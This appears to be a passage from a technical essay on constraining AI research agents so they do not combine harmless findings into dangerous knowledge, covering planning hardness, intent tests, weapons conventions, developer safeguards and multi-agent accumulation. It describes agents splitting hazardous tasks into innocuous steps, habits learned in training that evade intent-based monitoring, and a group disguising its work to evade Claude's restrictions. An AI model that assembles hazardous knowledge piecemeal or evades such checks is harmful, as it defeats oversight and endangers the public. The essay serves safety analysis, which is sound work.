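The constrained MDP, which limits the expected total cost, is the easy case. Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. The expected reward and the expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so the problem is

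$$\max_x \sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d$$

The probabilities also have to be consistent from one step to the next:

$$\sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x_t(s,a)$$

Every line is linear in $x$, so the problem is a linear program if the transition probabilities are known, as Lu and Yi (2026) note in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

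The limit applies only to an average, which makes this problem easy but leaves the limit too weak for knowledge, because the agent can still acquire X in some runs. A limit of zero on a cost that detects X would prevent this. But the state would then have to include the knowledge set, and with $n$ findings the program could need variables for $2^n$ different knowledge sets.

### Budgets that apply to every run

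An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget in every run, which makes the problem NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would also give one for thousands of other problems that no one has managed to solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

McMahan and Zhu prove the hardness by encoding the knapsack problem, in which someone picks the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited capacity. At step $i$, the agent takes or leaves item $i$. Taking it earns its value as a reward and adds its weight to the cost. The budget is the bag's capacity, so the best policy is the best way to pack the bag. The construction needs only one state and two actions, with known whole-number costs and rewards, so the difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty or a complicated environment.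 The exact classification is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution is also quick to check. Choosing at random doesn't help, because every run must fit the budget and the agent can do at least as well by always following the most rewarding one.

With two budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. Suppose the first budget caps the total weight of the items taken at 100. The second budget is 0. Taking an item reduces the amount used under this budget by the item's weight, and the last step always uses 100 units. To satisfy both budgets, the agent must take items that weigh exactly 100 in total, and deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-hard.

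A research agent's problem is easier, because findings earn no credits and running no experiments is always within budget. But if the operators also require a minimum amount of research, the problem is hard again, because finding a plan that reaches the minimum without exceeding the budget is the knapsack problem.

McMahan and Zhu's exact method adds the running total to the state. It works forward from a total of zero, keeping only the totals the agent can reach by actions certain to stay within budget. An ordinary algorithm can then solve the enlarged problem in time proportional to the number of different totals. If the charges are whole numbers and the budget is 20, there are at most 21 totals, however many experiments there are. If 50 experiments have charges of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every subset has a different total, so a large enough budget allows about $10^{15}$ totals.

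In tests with random charges between 0 and 1, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. A faster version rounds the charges down so that fewer totals are possible. It handled 100 steps in two seconds and guarantees that the agent exceeds the budget by no more than 10%.

An overrun of 10% could be enough for the agent to obtain X. McMahan and Zhu can rule out overruns by starting the faster version with a smaller budget, but a small cut can sharply reduce the best reward. If A, B, C and D each use 1 unit of the budget and E and F use none, lowering the budget from 2 to 1.9 reduces the best reward from 12 to 8. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, the loss was small.

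McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, avoids overruns by first finding, for each amount of reward, the lowest cost of earning at least that much. The algorithm then picks the largest amount that the budget can cover. With unit charges, the lowest costs of earning 3, 8, 12, 15 and 17 points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, so a budget of 1 unit allows at most 8 points.

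The state now includes the reward $v$ that the agent still has to earn. When the agent takes an action, it also sets a new target $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state, and these must satisfy

$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v_{s'} \ge v$$

The algorithm rounds the rewards instead of the costs, so the rounding can lower the agent's reward but can't make it exceed the budget. If the rewards are never negative, the policy earns at least $1 - \varepsilon$ times the best possible reward, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\varepsilon$. The algorithm may still be slow, because the bound on its running time includes the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states. These two factors alone multiply to $10^{19}$ for 100 steps and 10 states.

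This result is compatible with the earlier proofs. The knapsack proof rules out an exact polynomial-time algorithm for a single budget (assuming P ≠ NP), and McMahan's algorithm is approximate. The proof for two budgets also rules out approximation, but McMahan's algorithm handles only one. The algorithm also doesn't cover limits on the probability of overspending, for which approximation is provably hard too.

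Letting a policy use its history can even make a problem easier. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) require the expected discounted cost from each moment onward to stay within a limit set by the current state. In their example, the agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and always moves to $s_3$, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit is 0 at $s_1$ and 1 elsewhere. A policy with memory can take the action in runs that began at $s_2$, whereas a policy that ignores history can never take it, because it would violate the limit in runs that began at $s_1$.

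They prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, but that a nearly optimal policy with memory can be found in polynomial time if small constraint violations are allowed. The policy needs to store only two numbers, its target reward and target cost for the remaining steps, rather than its whole history. But the cost still depends only on the current state and action, so a ban on combinations would again require including the knowledge set in the state.

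### The most valuable set without a forbidden pair

Planning is also hard when each derivation set has its own budget. Suppose all the derivation sets are pairs and the agent has time for every experiment. Let $r_i$ be the value of finding $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the agent acquires it and 0 otherwise. The best safe plan solves

$$\max_z \sum_i r_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i + z_j \le 1 \;\text{ for every forbidden pair } \{i,j\}, \quad z_i \in \{0,1\}$$

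The findings and forbidden pairs form a graph, with a point for each finding and a line joining the two findings in each forbidden pair. A set of findings avoids X exactly when no line joins two of its points. Mathematicians call such a set independent, so the best safe plan is the independent set with the highest total value. Any such graph also defines a research project, with one experiment per point and one forbidden pair per line. An algorithm that could find the best safe plan for every such project would therefore solve the maximum-weight independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

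Approximation is also hard in general. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value, whether 90% or 1%. Taking the most valuable permitted finding first can yield far less than the best value. If one finding worth 5 points forms a forbidden pair with each of 20 others worth 4 points apiece, an agent that takes it first ends up with 5 points when 80 were possible.

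Linear programming doesn't help either. Suppose there are 100 findings worth 1 point each and any two of them yield X, so a safe agent can have only one. If $z_i$ may be a fraction, setting every $z_i$ to one half satisfies all the limits and appears to earn 50 points. An agent could achieve this average by doing all the experiments in half its runs and none in the rest, but it would then acquire X half the time.

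The problem is much easier for some patterns of forbidden pairs. If there are two laboratories and every forbidden pair combines a finding from one with a finding from the other, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact optimum. If all findings are equally valuable and each has few conflicts, the agent can approximate the optimum by repeatedly keeping the finding with the fewest remaining conflicts and discarding those that conflict with it. When no finding conflicts with more than $\Delta$ others, this keeps at least $3/(\Delta+2)$ of the largest possible number, or at least half if $\Delta$ is 4.

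Limiting how many findings the agent gives up is easier. The agent can pick any forbidden pair, give up both findings, and repeat until no forbidden pair remains. Every safe plan must give up at least one finding from each of those pairs, so this method gives up at most twice as many as necessary. But the guarantee is weak when every safe plan must give up a large share of the findings. For the six experiments, the method discards A, B, C and D and keeps only E and F, although giving up two findings would have been enough.

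### Findings that overlap and findings that complement each other

Let $F(S)$ be the value of a set of findings $S$, and write the gain from adding finding $v$ as

$$F(v \mid S) = F(S \cup \{v\}) - F(S)$$

$F$ is submodular if this gain never rises as $S$ grows, and supermodular if it never falls. Repeating a measurement is usually submodular, because each repetition adds less value. Supermodular functions describe pieces that complement each other. For example, if $F$ is 1 when $S$ contains both A and B and 0 otherwise, adding B raises $F$ by 1 only if $S$ already contains A.

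In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) study agents with submodular, or diminishing, rewards, such as a drone that surveys gorilla nests and learns less from areas near those it has already covered. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible reward, even when the outcome of every action is certain. The result also applies to general rewards on sets, which include submodular ones.

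The difficulty comes partly from having to pass through some states to reach others. If the agent can reach almost any state from any other, and some further conditions hold, the paper's algorithm can guarantee about 63% of the best reward. The six experiments are similar in that the agent can run any remaining experiment next. A laboratory in which each experiment depends on earlier preparations is closer to the drone's situation.

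De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024), in *Global Reinforcement Learning*, also cover complementary rewards. Their algorithm replaces the reward with an additive one that is exact for the current plan and never too high for any other. It then solves the resulting ordinary MDP and repeats the process from the new plan. The guarantee depends on the curvature $k$, which measures how far the reward is from additive. For a supermodular reward on a full set of findings $V$,

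$$k = 1 - \min_{v \in V} \frac{F(v)}{F(v \mid V \setminus \{v\})}$$

The fraction compares a finding's value on its own with its value once the agent has everything else. For a submodular reward, the fraction is the other way up. After one round, the algorithm loses at most a share $k$ of the best reward in the submodular case and $(2k - k^2)/(1-k)$ in the supermodular case. This leaves the following shares:

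| Curvature | Guaranteed share, diminishing rewards | Guaranteed share, complementary rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 60% | None |

Better algorithms can't fully close this gap. De Santi and colleagues prove that for any level of supermodular curvature $k$, there are problems in which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $1-k$ of the best reward, unless P = NP. Two pieces that have value only together have a curvature of 1, so the guaranteed fraction is zero. The algorithm can also get stuck on such pieces. If its current plan contains neither A nor B, the additive reward for each is zero, so adding either one doesn't improve the plan's score.

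In practice, the algorithm did much better than this. In a simulated task that combined diminishing and complementary rewards with a curvature of 1, it found the optimal plan when the outcomes of actions were certain.

All these results concern rewards, and they don't automatically carry over to constraints. Suppose instead that the research value is additive and the constraint is that $F$ must stay at zero, where $F$ is zero for the empty set and acquiring a finding never lowers it. If $F$ is submodular, its value for a set is at most the sum of its values for the individual findings. $F$ is therefore zero for a set exactly when it is zero for each finding alone, so a per-step check is enough, and the best plan is to take every finding that passes.

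If $F$ is supermodular, that check fails. The number of completed derivation sets is a supermodular cost, and when the derivation sets are pairs, keeping it at zero is the independent set problem. Knowledge whose pieces complement each other is therefore the worse case for both safety and computation.

Curvature is still useful when the limit is above zero. Since no finding ever adds more than $F(v)/(1-k)$, the operators can safely count that amount against the limit each time. With a curvature of 0.2, this is 1.25 times what the finding adds alone, so a modest margin covers all possible combinations. As $k$ approaches 1, the multiplier grows without bound. At $k = 1$, a piece can add nothing alone and still complete X later, so multiplying what it adds alone can't account for its later effect.

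### Beliefs and temporal logic

Information charges require the state to include the agent's belief, which makes planning harder still. When an agent observes only part of its environment, deciding whether some plan can earn a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it includes every problem in NP. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can answer the question in every case. The number of possible beliefs adds to the difficulty, since 20 experiments with two outcomes each can lead to about a million.

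Temporal logic can express requirements about endless runs, such as visiting a charging station again and again. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study agents that must keep revisiting one set of states forever with at least a given probability, while maximizing the probability of doing the same for another set. In one example, the agent can move from a central state to either of two targets, then returns to the center. If it always picks the same action at the center, it visits only one target. With one bit of memory recording which target it visited last, it can alternate between them.

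Memory is cheap here, but learning may not be. Wagner and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for each state and action is roughly

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $p$ is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities, $B$ (not a budget here) limits how long the agent takes to settle into its long-run behavior, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The first term is unavoidable, because a rare transition can decide whether the agent keeps returning to a target, and the learner may need about $1/p$ samples to see it.

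A ban on X is an easier special case because an agent that has X keeps it permanently, which removes the $1/p$ term. But $\varepsilon$ is also the error in the probability of avoiding X, so an error of 1 in 10,000 makes $1/\varepsilon^2$ equal to 100 million.

### Learning from rare violations

An agent that learns by trial and error also has to work out which steps led to a violation, since a penalty at the end of a run can discourage harmless steps too.

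Prajapat and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the score for the run into the gain or loss at each step. If the agent runs A, E, B and F, the penalty falls on B, which completes X. Each action is scored on the gains and losses from that step onward, so F is no longer discouraged, but A and E still are. The algorithm needs many runs to learn that E made no difference. It also needs a score for every partial history, which a learned safety model could supply only where it is reliable.

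The learner may rarely see a violation. Suppose an agent runs 10 of 100 experiments, chosen at random. If X requires two particular experiments, the agent will run both in about 1 run in 110. If X requires five, it will run all of them in about 1 run in 300,000. A learner could train for a long time without finding out that the combination exists, and a later policy could seek out those five experiments because they are valuable for other reasons.

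Testing a finished policy has the same difficulty. If the policy acquires X with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, the testers need this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show that an agent yields X in no more than 1 in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs without X, or about 47,000 in total if one run yields it. At a month per project, 30,000 runs would take 2,500 years of laboratory time, so most of the testing would have to take place in simulation. A rate of 1 in 10,000 also isn't especially reassuring for a widely used agent, because over 10,000 projects there is a 63% chance that at least one yields X.

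The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, that the policy stays the same, and that the testers detect every violation. If they detect only 80% of violations, they need about 37,500 clean runs. Every further round of training produces a new policy, so the old tests are no longer proof.

Lu and Yi study limits on the probability that a run exceeds its budget. They estimate the transition probabilities once for every state and action, so they don't have to test each policy separately. By adding the remaining budget to the state, they can use those estimates to calculate a cautious upper bound on this probability for any policy, including one chosen after seeing the data.

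The amount of data needed grows with $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the margin by which the best comparison policy must stay below the permitted violation probability. A margin of 0.1 percentage points therefore requires 100 times as much data as a margin of 1 point, at least when this part of the requirement dominates. They prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. However, they assume that a planner can solve the optimization problem, so the result covers the amount of data but not the computing time.

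Lu and Yi, like Wagner and colleagues, assume a simulator that returns sample outcomes for any action in any state. Operators of research agents rarely have such a simulator.

### Worst-case hardness and real agents

Assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, but particular projects may still be easy. The best exact algorithms for finding the largest independent set among $n$ findings take time that grows roughly as $1.2^n$. A computer can manage this for 100 findings, where $1.2^n$ is about 80 million, but not for 500, where it is more than $10^{39}$. Projects with many findings may still have a structure that makes the problem easier, and McMahan and Zhu acknowledge that worst-case analysis may be too pessimistic.

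A hard planning problem doesn't make the constraint hard to enforce if the enforcer has a complete list of derivation sets to check proposals against. An agent that plans badly under this check loses research value, perhaps most of it, but doesn't acquire X.

Operators also can't rely on computational hardness to stop an agent from deriving X. An agent that is rewarded for X needs to find only one derivation set, not the best safe plan. If X follows from some pair among 100 findings, the agent has to try at most 4,950 pairs.

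The danger is that operators will relax the limit to make the problem easier, for example by replacing a limit on every run with a limit on the average, or by rounding charges down without reducing the budget. If the exact problem is too slow to solve, they should choose an approximation that gives up reward, as McMahan does, and keeps the constraint intact.

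## Restricting by purpose or by content

Every limit that can keep the agent from learning X depends on what the agent would know after a step. Operators could instead allow or refuse a step based on why someone wants it. Arms-control treaties and AI developers use both kinds of rule, but a rule about purpose can't stop an agent from learning X if it has no interest in X.

A content-conditioned rule restricts a step according to what the agent would then know. An intent-conditioned rule restricts it according to the purpose behind it. Let $K$ be the agent's knowledge set, $y$ a finding that step $a$ could produce, and $G(a)$ the set of outcomes for the sake of which someone takes the step. The content rule is

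$$\text{refuse } a \text{ if } X \in \Omega(K \cup \{y\}, R) \text{ for some possible } y$$

and the purpose rule is

$$\text{refuse } a \text{ if } X \in G(a)$$

Suppose the agent earns points for A and B but nothing for X. The content rule lets it run A but not B afterwards. The purpose rule lets it run both, because it runs each experiment for the points that experiment earns. After two steps it has X without having broken the purpose rule.

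### The user's purpose and the agent's purpose

The "someone" in the purpose rule could be the user who sets the task or the agent that chooses the steps, and the two can want different things. Take an agent that holds A and proposes B:

| Situation | Content rule | Rule on the agent's purpose | Rule on the user's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants harmless research, and the agent earns points only for the pieces | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
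| The user wants harmless research, but the agent earns points for X | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| The user secretly wants X, and the agent earns points only for the pieces | Refuse | Approve | Refuse, but only if the operators discover the secret |

Operators need facts about people, such as who they are and where they work, to apply a rule about users. A rule about agents requires a definition of intention that applies to a machine.

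### Testing whether the agent wanted X

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a slightly different definition, in which an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still have lit the fire if the car would have been destroyed anyway, but not if he had been sure of getting the money, so he intended only to get the money.

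A research agent took a step in order to get X if it would not have chosen that step had the step contributed nothing to X. Suppose the agent holds C and has time for one more experiment. Experiment A is worth 5 points, while D is worth 2 and also gets the agent X. If X earns no points, the agent runs A. If X earns 10 points, it runs D for a total of 12. If the agent were guaranteed X whichever experiment it ran, A would bring its total to 15 and D would still bring it to 12, so it would switch to A. It therefore ran D in order to get X.

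The formal version compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat\pi$ from a chosen reference set. For a set of outcomes $Y$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y \leftarrow Y_\pi}\big]$$

where $U$ is the total reward. The right-hand side is the expected reward of the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ turned out as they would have under $\pi$. The agent intends X if X belongs to a set $Y$ that meets this condition and has no smaller subset that also meets it. (The full definition holds outcomes fixed only in particular circumstances, so that an agent doesn't count as intending something that chance would have brought about anyway.)

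Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can influence the outcome and the outcome can influence its reward. An agent whose reward doesn't depend on X, even indirectly, cannot intend X, so better monitoring of its purposes would not help.

Lawyers also use a broader notion, indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. If Bob knew the car would burn, he indirectly intended to destroy it. A rule against indirect intent would stop an agent that ran A and B for their own value while knowing that they yield X, but not an agent that hadn't noticed the connection and might do so the next day.

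### Mixed purposes and learned habits

The simple test fails when a step serves two purposes. Suppose the agent holds A, has time for one more experiment and earns 10 points for X. It runs B, which is worth 4 points by itself plus 10 for X. If X were guaranteed, B would still be worth 14 and the next-best option, C, would be worth 13, so the agent would still run B. It therefore passes the test even though most of its reward comes from X.

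Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same problem with a bomber who wants two people dead and would act for either death alone. The simple test implies that he intended neither. The formal definition avoids this by treating several outcomes together. If both X and B's 4 points are guaranteed, C is worth 3 + 4 + 10 = 17, which is more than 14. Neither guarantee is enough alone, so X belongs to a smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that makes C the better choice, and it counts as intended. For an agent that earns nothing for X, guaranteeing B's points is enough, so X does not count as intended.

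This repair depends on how someone draws the model. If the model has a single variable for the finding B, which leads both to B's points and to X, guaranteeing B alone raises C to 17. The smallest set is then B alone, so X no longer counts as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have the same problem with a student who studies for good grades and for the job that good grades bring. Their definition misses her interest in the job until they add a separate variable for the satisfaction she gets from the grades.

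Whether X counts as intended also depends on the reference set. Suppose the agent has time for two experiments, earns 10 points for X, and runs A and B for a total of 19 points. If the reviewer compares this plan only with running C and D, which is worth 15 points, X doesn't count as intended because both plans produce it. The same is true whenever the reviewer considers only plans that produce X. If the reviewer compares the plan with doing nothing, X counts as one of the reasons for it.

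Training can also produce behavior that leads to X without any aim that the test could detect. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was at the far end of the level, and the agent learned to run there and collected it that way. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there.

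A research agent that was rewarded for obtaining X in training might likewise learn to run D whenever it holds C. If the operators changed the simulation so that C and D no longer yielded X, the agent would still run D, and the test would detect no intention to obtain X. Yet the agent would obtain X every time in the real laboratory. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioral test agrees with their definition when the agent adapts optimally to every change and changes course only to gain reward, but an agent that acts from habit meets neither condition.

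They also tried the test on GPT-4 by rewriting a prompt so that an outcome had already happened and checking whether the answer changed. GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued after the user said "apple", as the definition predicts. Another case was harder to interpret. GPT-4 helped with a request for hazardous information, but refused when the user claimed to know it already. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 intended the user to learn it. But the extra sentence may have revealed the hazard, or GPT-4 may have recognized it all along and the new wording led it to favor caution over helpfulness.

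Operators who tested a research agent for an interest in X would have the same trouble with wording. They also couldn't guarantee X to a real agent without giving it X, so they would need a simulation in which A and B don't combine, and the agent would have to believe what it found there.

### Purposes and lists in the weapons conventions

Governments regulate materials and research whose danger depends on their use, and their rules restrict them by both purpose and content. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on purpose. Article I bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention doesn't list agents, so a laboratory can keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, and a country can't escape the ban by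 creating a new microbe.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also first restricts chemicals by purpose. Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as weapons unless a country intends them for a purpose the treaty allows, such as medicine or farming, and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, and countries must declare these chemicals and open them to inspection. A country may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on the most restrictive schedule, even for permitted purposes.

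Restricting by purpose and restricting by content each make up for a weakness in the other. An inspector can identify and weigh a listed chemical but can't observe a purpose. A rule based on purpose also covers new compounds, which a list misses until someone updates it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so many countries add lists through their own laws. Members of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls, keep common lists of agents, chemicals and equipment that require a license. They also control unlisted goods when an exporter learns that the buyer may want them for chemical or biological weapons.

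Rules about experiments are closer to the research agent's case, because they concern what someone would find out. A US government policy of 2012 required federal agencies to review life-science projects that involved both one of 15 listed agents and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment. For each such project, the agency had to judge whether someone could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm. A scientist with excellent motives could fall under the policy, because agencies had to consider how others might use the results.

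The phrase "types and quantities" in both conventions suggests a way to check an agent's purpose from the outside. Operators could ask whether the agent's declared project needs the proposed step. An agent assigned to study E and F has no justification for running C and D. But this check would approve both A and B for a project that needed them.

The conventions also have an advantage that operators lack, because a country that changes its plans can destroy a stockpile while inspectors watch. An agent that obtained A and B for a good purpose still has X when the purpose changes.

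### Developers' policies on intentions and split tasks

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to consider users' reasons even though it usually can't verify them. A stated reason can make a harmless interpretation more or less likely, and a user who lies to get help is partly responsible for the result.

Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them, as if setting a policy. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. The reasoning amounts to a simple comparison. If a share $p$ of users would cause harm $H$ each and the rest would each gain a benefit $b$, helping does more harm than good when

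$$pH > (1-p)\,b$$

If one user in 1,000 is harmful, the harm has to exceed 999 times the benefit, and if one in a million is, the harm has to be about a million times the benefit.

Anthropic adds that this way of thinking can help when users split a harmful task into parts that seem harmless. If X is dangerous enough and a few of the people who ask for B already have A, the best policy may be to refuse B to everyone. That would stop the split task but also deny B to people who don't have A. To refuse B only after A, Claude would need a record of the user's earlier requests, including those from other conversations.

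OpenAI moved further from judging users' intentions with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that its earlier models learned to refuse when a prompt suggested bad intent. One of them, o3, fully answered a neutrally worded technical request but refused a more suspicious version that asked for the same information. The new method, called safe completion, scores the answer instead. One model rates its safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

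$$r = h \cdot s$$

A complete but clearly dangerous answer might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A general answer without the dangerous details might have $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as the safety policy allows. Under OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A user's stated purpose can only restrict the answer further. If a user clearly states an intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others.

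Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe answers to ambiguous requests 9 percentage points more often than o3, though the two models differ in many other ways. The researchers also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests, about as safe on other requests, and more helpful. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version, and found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe.

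*DUAL-Bench* (2025), an outside test of models that handle both images and text, was less encouraging. The GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions, at only 7.9% on average.

Safe completion is a content rule for single answers, so it misses combinations, like other per-step checks. The scoring models receive only the prompt and the final response, so an answer that provides A and a later answer that provides B can each get $s = 1$. The model is then rewarded for making both answers as helpful as possible.

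### Access for verified researchers

Developers have begun to verify some users' claims. To use OpenAI's general models for biology under its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organization must prove its identity and have a research purpose that fits its mission. It may use the program only for the activities in its approved application. Giving false information is a material breach of contract, and the organization must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets similar conditions for a specialized model, which has been available to eligible organizations worldwide since September 11, 2026. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some researchers with beneficial aims.

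Anthropic first restricted Fable 5 by topic. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the model passes requests on dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology to another model, Opus 5, which makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic promised access for vetted researchers, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a biology access program developed with the US government.

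*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the general case for such programs. Whether an ambiguous request is harmful depends on who makes it and why, and the text alone can't establish this because anyone can invent a plausible background. Wybitul therefore proposes sorting sensitive answers into categories and requiring a credential for each. An identity check, at less than \$2 per user, might be enough for moderate risks, while the highest risks would require an existing safety certification. People who split a dangerous question into ordinary-looking ones would then need real credentials.

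The argument is strongest for requests that developers already refuse. Wybitul says that verification can be a strict improvement for these requests, since users who don't want to verify are no worse off. But the comparison leaves out the people a dangerous user might harm. Verification strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries" still lets through a few whom a blanket refusal would have stopped. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm those few could do.

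Verification is harder to justify for answers that are now freely available. Wybitul estimates that requiring it for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of queries, and compares this with the roughly 0.5% that one existing safety system wrongly refuses. However, a share of all queries does not show how the burden is distributed, since most users would never notice the requirement while a virologist might encounter it in almost every conversation. Wybitul also acknowledges that some researchers live in countries without the right certificates, that linking identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance, and that the proposed framework has not been tested experimentally.

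Wybitul also cautions that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. The framework relies on experts to divide dangerous knowledge into such pieces and rate each one. As evidence that they can sometimes do this, Wybitul notes that the chemical convention's schedules include precursors as well as finished compounds. But if two pieces that combine into dangerous knowledge are in separate categories, and a researcher has a credential for each, the system releases both. The operators could prevent this by never giving one person both credentials, which would turn the framework into a Chinese Wall. It would then also stop a trustworthy researcher who needed both pieces from getting them.

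### False declarations and accidental discoveries

A declared purpose is weak evidence if lying is easy. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask for B want it in order to complete X. If every honest user and 95% of the dishonest ones state a legitimate purpose, the dishonest share among those who state one only falls to about 0.95 in 1,000. If instead an identity and affiliation check passes half of the honest users and 1% of the dishonest ones, the dishonest share falls to about one in 50,000. The check helps because it is hard to pass dishonestly, but half of the honest users lose access.

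A user's behavior may show that their declared purpose is false without revealing the true one. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, based on *New York Times* reporting, describes a group that evaded geographic restrictions and disguised its work. Anthropic cut off the group's access without knowing whether the group was trying to develop a weapon. Anthropic could act on the concealment alone, which is easier to establish than the purpose.

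Verification can't prevent accidental discovery. An honest, certified researcher may give a legitimate project to an agent that runs A and B because each is useful on its own. A content rule would stop the agent, but it would also stop a researcher who already knows X and needs B to develop a defense against it, even though refusing B to that researcher protects nobody.

For the most dangerous results, developers let purpose make the rule stricter but not less strict. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse substantial help toward weapons capable of mass casualties even to someone who is probably doing vaccine research. Nobody can get around such a rule by falsely declaring a harmless purpose. For less dangerous results, operators could use a content rule that refuses B after A by default, and let a verified person grant exceptions. That person needs to know which findings the agent already has,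 because approving B for an agent that has A means approving X.

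## Accumulation across many agents and the public literature

An enforcer can track one agent's findings perfectly and still miss X, because another agent may hold the other findings needed to derive it. Suppose two agents work on the six experiments, and the enforcer refuses any step that would complete a derivation set within the knowledge set of the agent taking it. Agent 1 runs A, C, E and F, while agent 2 runs B, D, E and F. Neither agent's record contains a complete derivation set, but anyone who reads both records can derive X in two ways.

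Two agents don't have to be unlucky for this to happen. Each can finish with any of the 36 harmless knowledge sets, which makes 1,296 combinations, and in 512 of them the two sets together contain X. Larger groups do worse. If each of $n$ agents runs one of A, B, C and D, chosen at random, the chance that the group as a whole avoids X is

$$\frac{4\,(2^n - 1)}{4^n}$$

This is 75% for two agents, 12% for five and 0.4% for ten.

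The repair is to check each proposal against the findings of the whole group $G$. If agent $i$ has the knowledge set $K_i$, the enforcer refuses a step with possible finding $y$ when

$$X \in \Omega\Big(\bigcup_{i \in G} K_i \cup \{y\},\, R\Big)$$

If each finding is counted once, the group can then earn 11 points, the same as a single agent, whereas separate checks would let it earn all 17. $G$ has to include every agent whose findings could reach the same reader. Information barriers between agents could keep A and B apart and let the group earn the other 6 points, but only if nobody, including the operators, reads the reports from both sides.

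### Thirty thousand small budgets

Limits in bits have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes the company's use of AI agents in its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the figure at over 30,000.

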